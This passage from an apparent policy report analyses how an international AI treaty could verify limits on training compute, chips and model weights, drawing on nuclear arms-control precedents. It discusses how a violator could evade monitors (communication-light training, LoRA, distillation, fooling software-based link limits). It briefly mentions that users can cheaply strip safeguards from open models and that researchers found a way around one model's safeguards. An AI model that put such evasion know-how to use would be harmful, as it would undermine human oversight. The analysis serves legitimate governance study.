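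In a project that Scher supervised, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each (*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, 2026). Training sent between 1 and 3 gigabytes a second from one server to the other. Answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second, roughly a hundred-thousandth as much. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second. Video generation also stayed well below that limit, and image generation peaked at about 0.7 megabytes a second.

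They then tried to get around the limit with DiLoCo, in which each server trains alone for many steps before the servers combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which their monitor could easily distinguish from inference.

A hard limit would be very restrictive for a frontier model. Sending the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B's weights once at 1 megabyte a second takes more than nine days. If a run has a million steps and the pods exchange weights every 500 steps, the exchanges alone would take about 51 years. A violator could compress the data or take fewer, larger steps, but would have to cut the exchange time roughly a hundredfold to finish within six months. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect reasonable limits to slow training by a factor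 of about 100, so a 29-day run would take nearly eight years.

The limit seems to burden lawful use only moderately. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, needs about 1.4 megabytes a second for text alone, so negotiators would have to set the limit somewhat higher than in the experiment. They have plenty of room to raise it, because training such a model takes roughly 100,000 times as much. Loading a new model into a pod would also exceed the limit, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the weights could first go to a server that inspectors trust, which would check them and pass them on.

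The more serious objection is that some training methods need little communication. Full reinforcement learning would be impractical with a nine-day transfer, because every pod needs the updated weights after each step. But a developer can use LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If the additional weights amount to a thousandth of the model, a pod could receive an update in under 14 minutes. Link limits may therefore protect well against a new pretraining run but poorly against a violator that improves a model it already has. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test LoRA or reinforcement learning.

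Their prototype would also do little against a determined government, because it runs as software on the owner's machines, and they describe it as trivially easy to fool. A prototype by Amodo, also from 2026, enforces the limit in dedicated network processors. The best version for preventing breakout would leave out the fast network between pods, so that a violator would have to buy and install one in view of the inspectors. This method seems the most promising of the five, since it works with existing chips and leaves most text services running.

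### Small separated clusters

Distance between chips could hinder training, much as missing cables could. A site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so a treaty could forbid large sites and require the fleet to be spread over many small ones.

However, sites can work together over the internet. Harack and colleagues assume that this would lose little efficiency, and conclude that rules have to cover small sites too. If 100 sites of 1,000 chips worked together at half the usual utilization, they would finish the training run in 58 days. Small clusters therefore add much to breakout time only if their outside connections are also limited, and pods inside one large building can achieve the same thing more cheaply.

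Separation would also make inspection harder. The 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would fill about 20,000 sites of this size, each with its own building, power supply and guards. Companies would pay for the duplication, and inspectors could no longer find much of the world's capacity at fewer than a hundred sites.

### Licenses that expire

Chips could also be designed to stop working without a current license. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, a regulator licenses each chip for a period of time or an amount of computation and renews the license only if the owner has followed the rules. If inspectors find a forbidden run or the owner expels them, the chips stop when their licenses run out.

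The license period has to be much shorter than the breakout time. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 chips about 29 days, so a 30-day license would cover all of it. Under a one-week license, the same chips could complete about a quarter of the run, but 700,000 chips could finish it. As fleets grow, the regulator would have to renew licenses every few days and eventually every few hours.

Lawful users would then depend on uninterrupted renewals. A technical fault or a political quarrel could shut down services across a country, and few governments would give a rival any say over the renewals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends caution with tools that both verify and enforce, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Requiring joint approval makes abuse less likely but also lets a violator's ally block the response.

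Licensing would be the strongest of the five methods if nobody could defeat it, because it stops a training run partway. But a government that owns the chips can study them for years and may find a way around the license before it decides to break out. The license would then add nothing to the setup time, and the other parties might still rely on it. Most existing chips would also need new hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test a secure processor to sit beside each chip, inside a tamper-proof case, in less than two years.

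### Powered-off reserves

The simplest way to stop a chip from training is to unplug it. Scher and Thiergart rate this feasible within a year, because inspectors can confirm it from a site's power draw. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, owners switch off any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors continuously check that it stays off.

This is also the most expensive method per chip. At $30,000 each, 100,000 idle H100s tie up $3 billion, and customers lose the work those chips could have done. Cutting power to the building would also stop any other computers in it.

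A reserve can even shorten breakout if the owner keeps it ready to run. Suppose a party operates 100,000 chips and stores another 900,000. If it can restart the reserve in two weeks, the million chips then need 2.9 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, for a total of 17 days instead of 29. The reserve shortens breakout unless restarting it takes at least 26 days. New START counted empty launchers because they too could be put back into use. Owners could lengthen the restart by removing the chips from their servers and storing them under seal in another country, as Iran did with its uranium, but companies would probably rather sell the chips than pay to store them this way.

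## Dealing with model weights that already exist

Slow links, licenses and idle reserves can delay a forbidden training run, but they can't undo a finished one. A treaty therefore needs rules for the weights such runs produce, and for the models companies trained before the treaty took effect.

### What a test leaves and what a training run leaves

| | Nuclear test | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| What remains | Measurements and a proven design | A working model |
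| What the next unit takes | Kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium for each weapon | A copy of a file |
| What using it takes | A missile or an aircraft | Chips and electricity |

Copying time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. On a 10-gigabit link, the calculation is:

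8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. But the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or a little over half a byte per parameter. It would cross the same link in 21 minutes and fit on one hard drive. Other countries can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, as Klyman and Piliero point out, but nobody at a border would notice a hard drive.

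### Why a missed violation is permanent

A government that discovers a forbidden training run a month after it ended can punish the violator, but it can't take the model away, because the violator may have stored copies at several sites. Destroying the hardware doesn't remove the model either. A country with too many missiles could return to compliance by scrapping the surplus, but a party that scraps its surplus chips keeps every model trained on them.

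Permanence raises the detection rate that a treaty needs. If monitors stop each attempted run with probability d, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − dⁿ

If the chance of stopping each run (d) is 90%, ten attempts (n) give a 65% chance that at least one forbidden model exists. If d is 99%, that chance falls to 10%. Inspectors who overlook a hidden missile this year may find it next year and have it destroyed, but a training run counts toward d only if they stop it before it finishes. Catching violators afterwards still helps because it discourages further attempts, which lowers n.

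A violator's advantage may fade even if it keeps the model weights indefinitely. Suppose a party secretly trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP when the cap is 10²⁶. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the cap stays fixed, lawful developers can match that model after 2.1 years. But if the parties lower the cap as fast as algorithms improve, lawful developers never catch up, so the better a treaty holds back capabilities, the longer the violator keeps its advantage.

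### Why nobody can prove deletion

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and revealed the program in 1993. IAEA inspectors compared the enriched uranium it presented with the operating records of its enrichment plant and found the amounts consistent. Small uncertainties remained, but each bomb had contained roughly 55 kilograms of uranium, so a hidden one would have left a large gap between the two. South Africa also destroyed its design documents. Nobody could prove that every copy was gone, but a surviving copy would have been of little use without uranium.

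Inspectors can verify the destruction of other physical things. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that states declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. Their draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require a certificate for every AI chip that an owner destroys.

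Inspectors can't verify that every copy of a model's weights has been destroyed. They can watch an engineer erase a drive, but they can't rule out copies on drives they have never heard of. Material accounting, which detects stolen uranium by finding a shortfall in the inventory, fails for weights because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place.

The parties could verify deletion more reliably for models that they monitor from the first day of training. If inspectors monitor every outgoing link and guards search for storage devices, the parties can be fairly confident that no copy has left the site. Kimi K3's weights would take 18 days to leave at 1 megabyte a second, the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested for links between servers. Erasing the drives on site would then probably destroy every copy. This can't work for any model that existed before the monitoring began.

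### Rules for models older than the treaty

Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By their count, between 50 and 100 models were above that level in mid-2025. They consider it impossible to stop people from using the ones whose weights are public, so their draft treaty would limit changes to existing models instead. Any further training of a pre-treaty model would count as post-training, which would be capped at 10²³ FLOP.

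That cap would rule out some important improvements. DeepSeek-V3 took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ in total. The difference between these rounded figures is ten times the cap, so the draft would probably have prohibited building R1 from V3.

The cap on post-training would be difficult to enforce on small clusters. The draft exempts groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents from monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, which they consider too slow to be practical. On the same assumptions, the cluster would reach the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. The exemption therefore weakens the limit on post-training existing models much more than the limit on training new ones.

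A cutoff date also gives developers a reason to hurry. Between the signing of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the date when its limit was to apply, both superpowers tested weapons well above 150 kilotons. Companies would gain more from a similar delay, because every large model they finished before the cutoff would stay legal. Negotiators could make the cutoff the day of signature and have developers submit a hash of each existing model that day. Inspectors would then presume that any large model was new unless it could be traced to a listed one. Developers would need records linking later versions to the original, since even slight further training changes the hash.

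The cutoff date for a freeze would decide which countries stay ahead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and India has objected to this division ever since. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A freeze would turn that lag into a lasting disadvantage, so Beijing would probably want permission to catch up first.

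None of these rules is enough if an existing model is already dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues write that governments would then have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures than their draft contains. Governments may soon face this situation. In June 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its Mythos 5 model, for defensive work, because it considered the model so good at breaking into software. A treaty could restrict who hosts closed models like this one and for whom, but for models whose weights are public, it can only limit further training and the supply of chips.

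### Treating weights as the design and chips as the material

Supporters of a hardware ceiling have a good reply to the problem of copying. They can compare weights to the design of a bomb, and chips to its fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium. The basic principles of bomb design have been public for decades, and nonproliferation has worked mainly by controlling the material. On this view, a party with copied weights but no chips is like a state with a bomb design but no fissile material.

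The formulas for training and inference show how much the chips matter. Since training takes about three times as many FLOP per token as inference, the compute of a run on 15 trillion tokens, close to what Meta used for Llama 3.1, could generate about 45 trillion tokens, whatever the size of the model. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second for 90 days, the number of copies is:

45 × 10¹² / (50 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 116,000

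A cluster that trained the model in 90 days could run up to 116,000 copies continuously for the next 90. The real number would be lower because utilization is lower in inference than in training. If utilization fell from 40% to 10%, the cluster could run 29,000 copies. A party with a hundredth of the cluster could run only 290 copies, whether it had trained, stolen or downloaded the model.

Large models also need a minimum amount of hardware, so few people can run Kimi K3 at a useful speed, even though anyone can download it. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running it. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, too little to hold K3, which takes up 1.56 terabytes.

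A ceiling that lets commercial services continue would still allow a lot of use. Kimi K3 activates only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so generating a token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a quarter of what Llama 3.1 405B needs. At 10% utilization, 1,000 H100-equivalents could run about 9,600 copies, each generating 50 tokens a second, in a building with as much cooling equipment as a hotel. A party could also run a forbidden model on chips it holds lawfully. One percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 could run about 1.9 million copies of a model like K3, and an inspector who only counted chips would see nothing wrong. Uranium is less flexible because it can't be in a reactor and a bomb at the same time.

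The ceiling protects against some dangers more than others. A shortage of chips would hinder uses that need a great many copies of a model, such as replacing a company's research staff or running a country's surveillance. It would do less to prevent a break-in at one important computer system, which may take only a few copies.

### Cheaper inference and smaller models

The comparison with fissile material also assumes that the amount needed stays roughly constant, as it nearly has for bombs. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since declassified the fact that 4 kilograms can be enough. Physics prevents the amount from falling much further. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for the hardware that a given level of AI capability requires.

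That requirement has been falling quickly. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The French company Mistral offers a family of open models that starts at 3 billion parameters, small enough for phones and other devices outside data centers. In November, Willison (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter Chinese model on a laptop. At half a byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 14 gigabytes. A treaty that counts data center chips would not cover that laptop, and few governments would want a treaty that covered laptops.

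The hardware ceiling therefore delays access to each capability. If the hardware needed to run a model as good as K3 halved every year, the 64 chips would fall to 16 after two years, which is the size of the exempt clusters in the draft treaty, and to one after six years. The ceiling gives the most protection against the newest and largest models, which concern a treaty most, and little against abilities that have already reached small models.

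### How quickly capable models have spread

Developers have deliberately published the weights of the strongest open models. Kimi K3 came out in July, followed by Mistral's trillion-parameter Large 4 in October and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. Klyman and Piliero point out that users can cheaply remove such models' safeguards.

Governments have not tried very hard to stop the spread of open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the United States had restricted the use of Chinese models through government purchasing rules but had not imposed a general ban or put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. American, Chinese and French companies all release weights, so a treaty between only Washington and Beijing would leave out at least one important source of open models.

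### Protecting weights from theft

Closed models stay contained only if nobody steals them. RAND, an American research organization, defined five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), according to the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organized criminal groups and insiders |
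| 4 | The leading state hacking organizations in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The same organizations in their highest-priority operations |

RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would take help from national security agencies. Level 5 is the relevant level under a treaty between rival powers, because the most likely thieves are the other party's intelligence services. If new large training runs are illegal, stealing an existing model becomes the quickest way to get ahead, so a treaty that limits training without requiring better security might increase theft.

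Inspections make weights harder to secure, because every inspector and monitoring device could leak them. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem and dealt with it by covering warheads. The equivalent for weights is to show inspectors hashes and test results but never the file.

### Distillation

A rival can obtain part of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make versions that are cheaper to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled Claude in violation of Anthropic's terms, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges.

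In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with their government's knowledge, and they call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, and K3's weights were public less than seven weeks later.

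These accusers have an interest in attributing Chinese progress to copying, but later reporting partly supports their claim. People familiar with Z.AI's plans told reporters that its next flagship model was late partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. According to the same reporting, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to chips overseas, which suggests that computing power matters too. Distillation improves a model that somebody has already pretrained at great expense, so it reduces the need for chips but doesn't remove it.

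It is still a serious problem for a cap on training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model like K3 on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's output:

6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is below 10²² FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues propose to start monitoring training. A developer could therefore legally gain some of the abilities of a model trained far above the cap. Nuclear rivals learned less from one another's tests. Radioactive debris gave them clues about a device's design, but they still had to work out the rest and build the device themselves.

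A strict rule would add a stronger model's compute to the total of any weaker model trained on its outputs. That would go too far, because text written by AI is all over the internet and almost every new model trains on some of it. A narrower rule could prohibit deliberate training on the outputs of an illegal model, and inspectors could look for those outputs when they review training data. Inspectors would miss training runs too small for review, so model hosts would also have to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk.

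### Export controls on software and models

The United States has tried for decades to control the spread of software, with poor results. In the early 1990s, it classed strong encryption as a munition. After the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges, and in 2000 the government lifted most restrictions on encryption products for the general public. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* holds that the debates of that period established that the government can control intangible code. They did more to settle whether such controls are legal than whether they work. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on digital goods have fared far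 worse than controls on physical ones.

A Biden administration rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department nevertheless ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners, including those living in the United States, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been released three days earlier. The government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

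The restriction lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic in return promised to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. The episode also affected OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request.

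*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, goes too far in arguing that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist. The order ended all access within hours because Anthropic controlled the servers that ran the models, though it couldn't separate permitted users from forbidden ones. A similar letter to Moonshot in August would have achieved much less, since anyone with enough chips could already run K3 from a downloaded copy.

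The order also raised the question of whether letting a foreigner query a model counts as exporting it, which a treaty would have to answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does, because the user never sees the weights. Commerce could respond that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer. The essay replies that under American export rules, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as exporting its source code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the code from the program.

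An AI treaty could forbid handing over the weights of certain models while letting a party serve them to foreign customers from its own monitored data centers. The host could then cut off a customer or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. Neither is possible once the customer has the file. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly forbids nuclear powers to transfer weapons or control over them. The United States has long kept bombs at bases in allied European countries and maintains that this is lawful because it retains control.

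## Drafting the agreement: per-run cap, hardware ceiling or both

Nobody can recall a copied model, so a treaty has to stop forbidden training runs before they finish. It can limit the runs themselves, the chips or both. Four proposals put numbers on such limits. The strictest is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others are by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues (2025), in *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten collected their limits:

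| Draft | Training prohibited above | Training needs a license or monitoring above | Computing speed prohibited above | Computing speed needs a license or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (post-training: 10²³) | 10²² FLOP | No figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
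| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

The caps, 10²⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP, differ by a factor of a thousand. The higher one is twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, while dozens of models had already passed the lower one by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose the lower cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will make models of that size more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

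The speed limits matter as much as the caps. Miotti and colleagues propose the same cap as Aguirre but a lower speed limit. If each limit applies to a single cluster running at 40% of peak speed, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would allow needs almost eight years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with nine and a half months for the largest that Aguirre would allow.

### Nuclear clauses in the strictest draft

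Scher and colleagues want to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Scher and colleagues cite all the nuclear counterparts in this table as precedents, except the 1976 treaty.

| Clause | Nuclear counterpart | Difference that threatens it | Answer in the draft |
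|---|---|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | The 150-kiloton limit of 1974 | Better algorithms lower the compute that a capability needs | A ban on research into better algorithms, and a quick way to lower the limit |
| Approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP | START I's exchange of data from missile tests | A run gives off no signal that identifies it from afar | Advance reports, with inspectors at the site |
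| No post-training above 10²³ FLOP | The 1976 limit on civil explosions, which closed a way around the weapons limit | Copies of older models already exist | Any further training of an older model counts as post-training |
| Registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | START I's exchange of site coordinates and diagrams | Chips are small, numerous and mostly private | Sales records, searches, interviews and whistleblowers |
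| Consolidation of chips in monitored sites | START I's ban on keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites | The same chips train models and serve customers | Continuous checks on use, and no power for chips that inspectors can't check |

They add a sensible caution, that a precedent proves governments can accept a measure but not that it will work.

Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. This is much faster than ratifying an amendment, but a government whose companies preferred the old cap could block the change by refusing to approve it. Aguirre's proposal would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, which would require both powers to give up more control.

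Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away, but they would remember what they had read, and training code and data are much of what a rival needs to build the same model. The comparison with START I is weak here because a country that received missile test data still needed years and an industry to build a similar missile.

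Scher and colleagues would require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in either speed or memory. Chips in separate buildings count together if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second or if the chips work on the same task, so an owner can't avoid registration by splitting a cluster between two addresses. Small clusters would move to monitored sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

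The timetable for finding these clusters is less convincing. The treaty text gives parties 120 days to register and consolidate all of them, but an appendix allows two years to find those with fewer than 100 H100-equivalents. By the draft's figures, 100 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days, so a cluster just below that size could finish about six forbidden runs within those two years.

A bigger flaw is that the United States and China could each block inspections of suspected secret sites on their own territory. Each party could face up to 20 such inspections a year and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had agreed by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. An AI treaty should copy that default, or the two countries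 with the most chips will be the hardest to inspect.

If diplomacy and sanctions failed, parties could sabotage, seize or bomb the violator's AI hardware. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Iran needed its centrifuges to enrich more uranium, so destroying them delayed any bomb. Destroying a data center can stop a training run in progress but can't undo a finished one. Similarly, a state withdrawing under the draft would give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but it could keep copies of its models.

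### What a cap or a ceiling would miss

The largest run that a party can complete in a given time is:

C = N × p × u × T

As in the breakout formula, N is the number of chips, p their peak speed, u their utilization and T the time available. A per-run cap limits C, the total compute used in a training run, and a hardware ceiling limits N, so there are different ways around each.

| Route to a more capable AI | Cap alone | Ceiling alone | Both |
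|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a large lawful fleet to one huge run | Illegal, but possibly over in days | Legal | Illegal and slower |
| A very long run on a modest cluster | Illegal | Legal | Illegal |
| Stockpiling chips for a later breakout | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Running huge numbers of copies of an existing model | Legal | Restricted | Restricted |
| Better algorithms, or distillation with little compute | Legal | Legal | Legal |

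A ceiling strict enough to replace the cap would shut down most AI services. Suppose negotiators want any run of 10²⁶ FLOP to take at least six months, so that other governments have time to notice it. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, the formula gives:

N = 10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10⁷) ≈ 16,000 chips

Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if the training run to be prevented were as large as 10²⁷ FLOP, the hardware ceiling would be only 160,000 H100-equivalents.

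A per-run cap without hardware controls would let companies go on serving the public. But a government that decided to cheat could use all of the companies' chips, and inspectors would have no inventory to check for missing ones.

It would be better to combine a per-run cap with a complete register of chips and a limit on how many chips may have fast links to each other. Miotti and colleagues propose something close to this, with a limit of about 10,000 H100s. The limit has to cover links between sites too, because otherwise several legal clusters could share one run. A country could then own millions of chips without being able to use them quickly for a single pretraining run.

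Scher and colleagues also combine a cap with control of hardware. Their draft limits how many of a country's chips can stay unmonitored but sets no fixed ceiling on the total. The Executive Council can restrict yearly production if stocks grow large enough for a quick breakout. The draft is also the only one of the four for which Koopmanschap and Barten list a separate prohibition on large post-training runs.

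### Declaring large runs without capping them

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a milder agreement. The United States and China would declare every training run above a set size in advance and let a joint body monitor it, but the agreement would not limit how large a run could be. Companies would keep tamper-evident records. The joint body would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if the two didn't match.

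Each side would gain warning of what the other was building. Nobody would have to give up a model, so each side would have less reason to cheat than under a cap, and a threshold set too low would add paperwork rather than stop useful work. Monitors would still have to find undeclared runs. Daley also concedes that the bargain depends on what the leading country expects. If that country thinks a small lead could become a lasting monopoly, it has no reason to warn its rival.

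Even this agreement would expose secrets. To check the size of a run, monitors may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From the same records they could work out how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, or which sites do military work. Daley points out that AI makes the problem worse, because it lets monitors learn more from the same data, including data they stored years earlier. Governments may respond by sharing less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic critics of the agreement then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

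The argument builds on work by two political scientists. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. A deal has to be transparent enough to deter cheating. For a deal without inspections, they prove that this requires:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret effort succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' combined savings from the deal, which is the most a cheater can lose. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected punishment and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

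As an invented example, let S = 10, G = 40, k = 1 and λ = 0.2, with no discounting (δ = 1). The temptation is then 7, and the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least 63%. If G rises to 60, the temptation rises to 11, and the deal fails even if detection is certain.

The speed of training also matters, because Coe and Vaynman assume that each round is short enough for the monitoring state to react before its rival gets far. A training run that finishes before anyone can react corresponds to a λ near 1. With λ = 0.9 and G back at 40, the temptation is 35, far more than the maximum punishment of 10. Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone knows immediately when the cheater succeeds, but a government could keep a finished model secret.

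Inspections raise τ, but what inspectors learn must not give the monitoring state so large a military advantage that it would rather break the deal and exploit what it knows. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both sides, as Coe and Vaynman find in Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein's government had no weapons to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered large warships, which spies could verify without inspections. Scher and colleagues cite these naval limits as a precedent for registering chips, but a rack of chips would be much harder for spies to count than battleships.

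Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extended this work to 24 military technologies. They asked how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of each technology, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. They found that arms control almost always failed for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology is confined to a few specialized industries, so states could accept intensive inspections without exposing much else.

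AI computing is used almost everywhere, so inspectors would see far more than a treaty needs. A per-run cap also requires them to tell a forbidden run from ordinary work on the same chips, which puts it close to the combination that nearly always failed. Counting chips avoids the second problem, which is a strong reason to base as much of an agreement as possible on counting.

Harack (2026) argues more optimistically in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. Daley also wants tools that separate evidence of compliance from other information, but considers it unproven that they would withstand a hostile government. Both could be right, because a device may keep its own data secret while a rival learns the rest from satellites, job advertisements and publications.

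Past practice somewhat supports starting with light checks. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, finds that oversight in arms control only partly increases with a weapon's danger. It concludes that AI rules are most feasible with less intrusive checks, such as monitoring that begins when a model passes a threshold. This is much better evidence that governments would accept light checks than that such checks would catch a determined cheater.

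### How much doubt to accept

No system will catch every violation, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. The test-ban talks of 1963 stalled over this question. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought American diplomats had already indicated that about three would be enough, which the United States denied. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work.

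A calculation can show how much the extra four visits would have improved the chance of finding a secret test, but not whether that improvement justified them. Suppose 50 tremors a year looked suspicious, ten of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose which ones to visit at random. Three visits would have had a 50% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have had an 81% chance. If only one tremor had been a test, the chances would have been 6% and 14%.

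Opponents of a test ban could also point to ways of hiding a test, such as muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity. Whether a country could do this in secret depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and leaks. Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, notes that opponents could choose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater. Opponents of an AI treaty could do the same with every imaginable way of hiding a training run. Daley therefore recommends that both sides agree on which threats to test before testing begins, and that independent teams repeat the tests. Panda and McKeon similarly warn people working on AI verification against planning around the worst case.

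The United States later adopted a standard that tolerates some cheating. During the Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1988, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, explained what "effective verification" meant. The United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. In other words:

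time to detect + time to respond < time until the violator benefits

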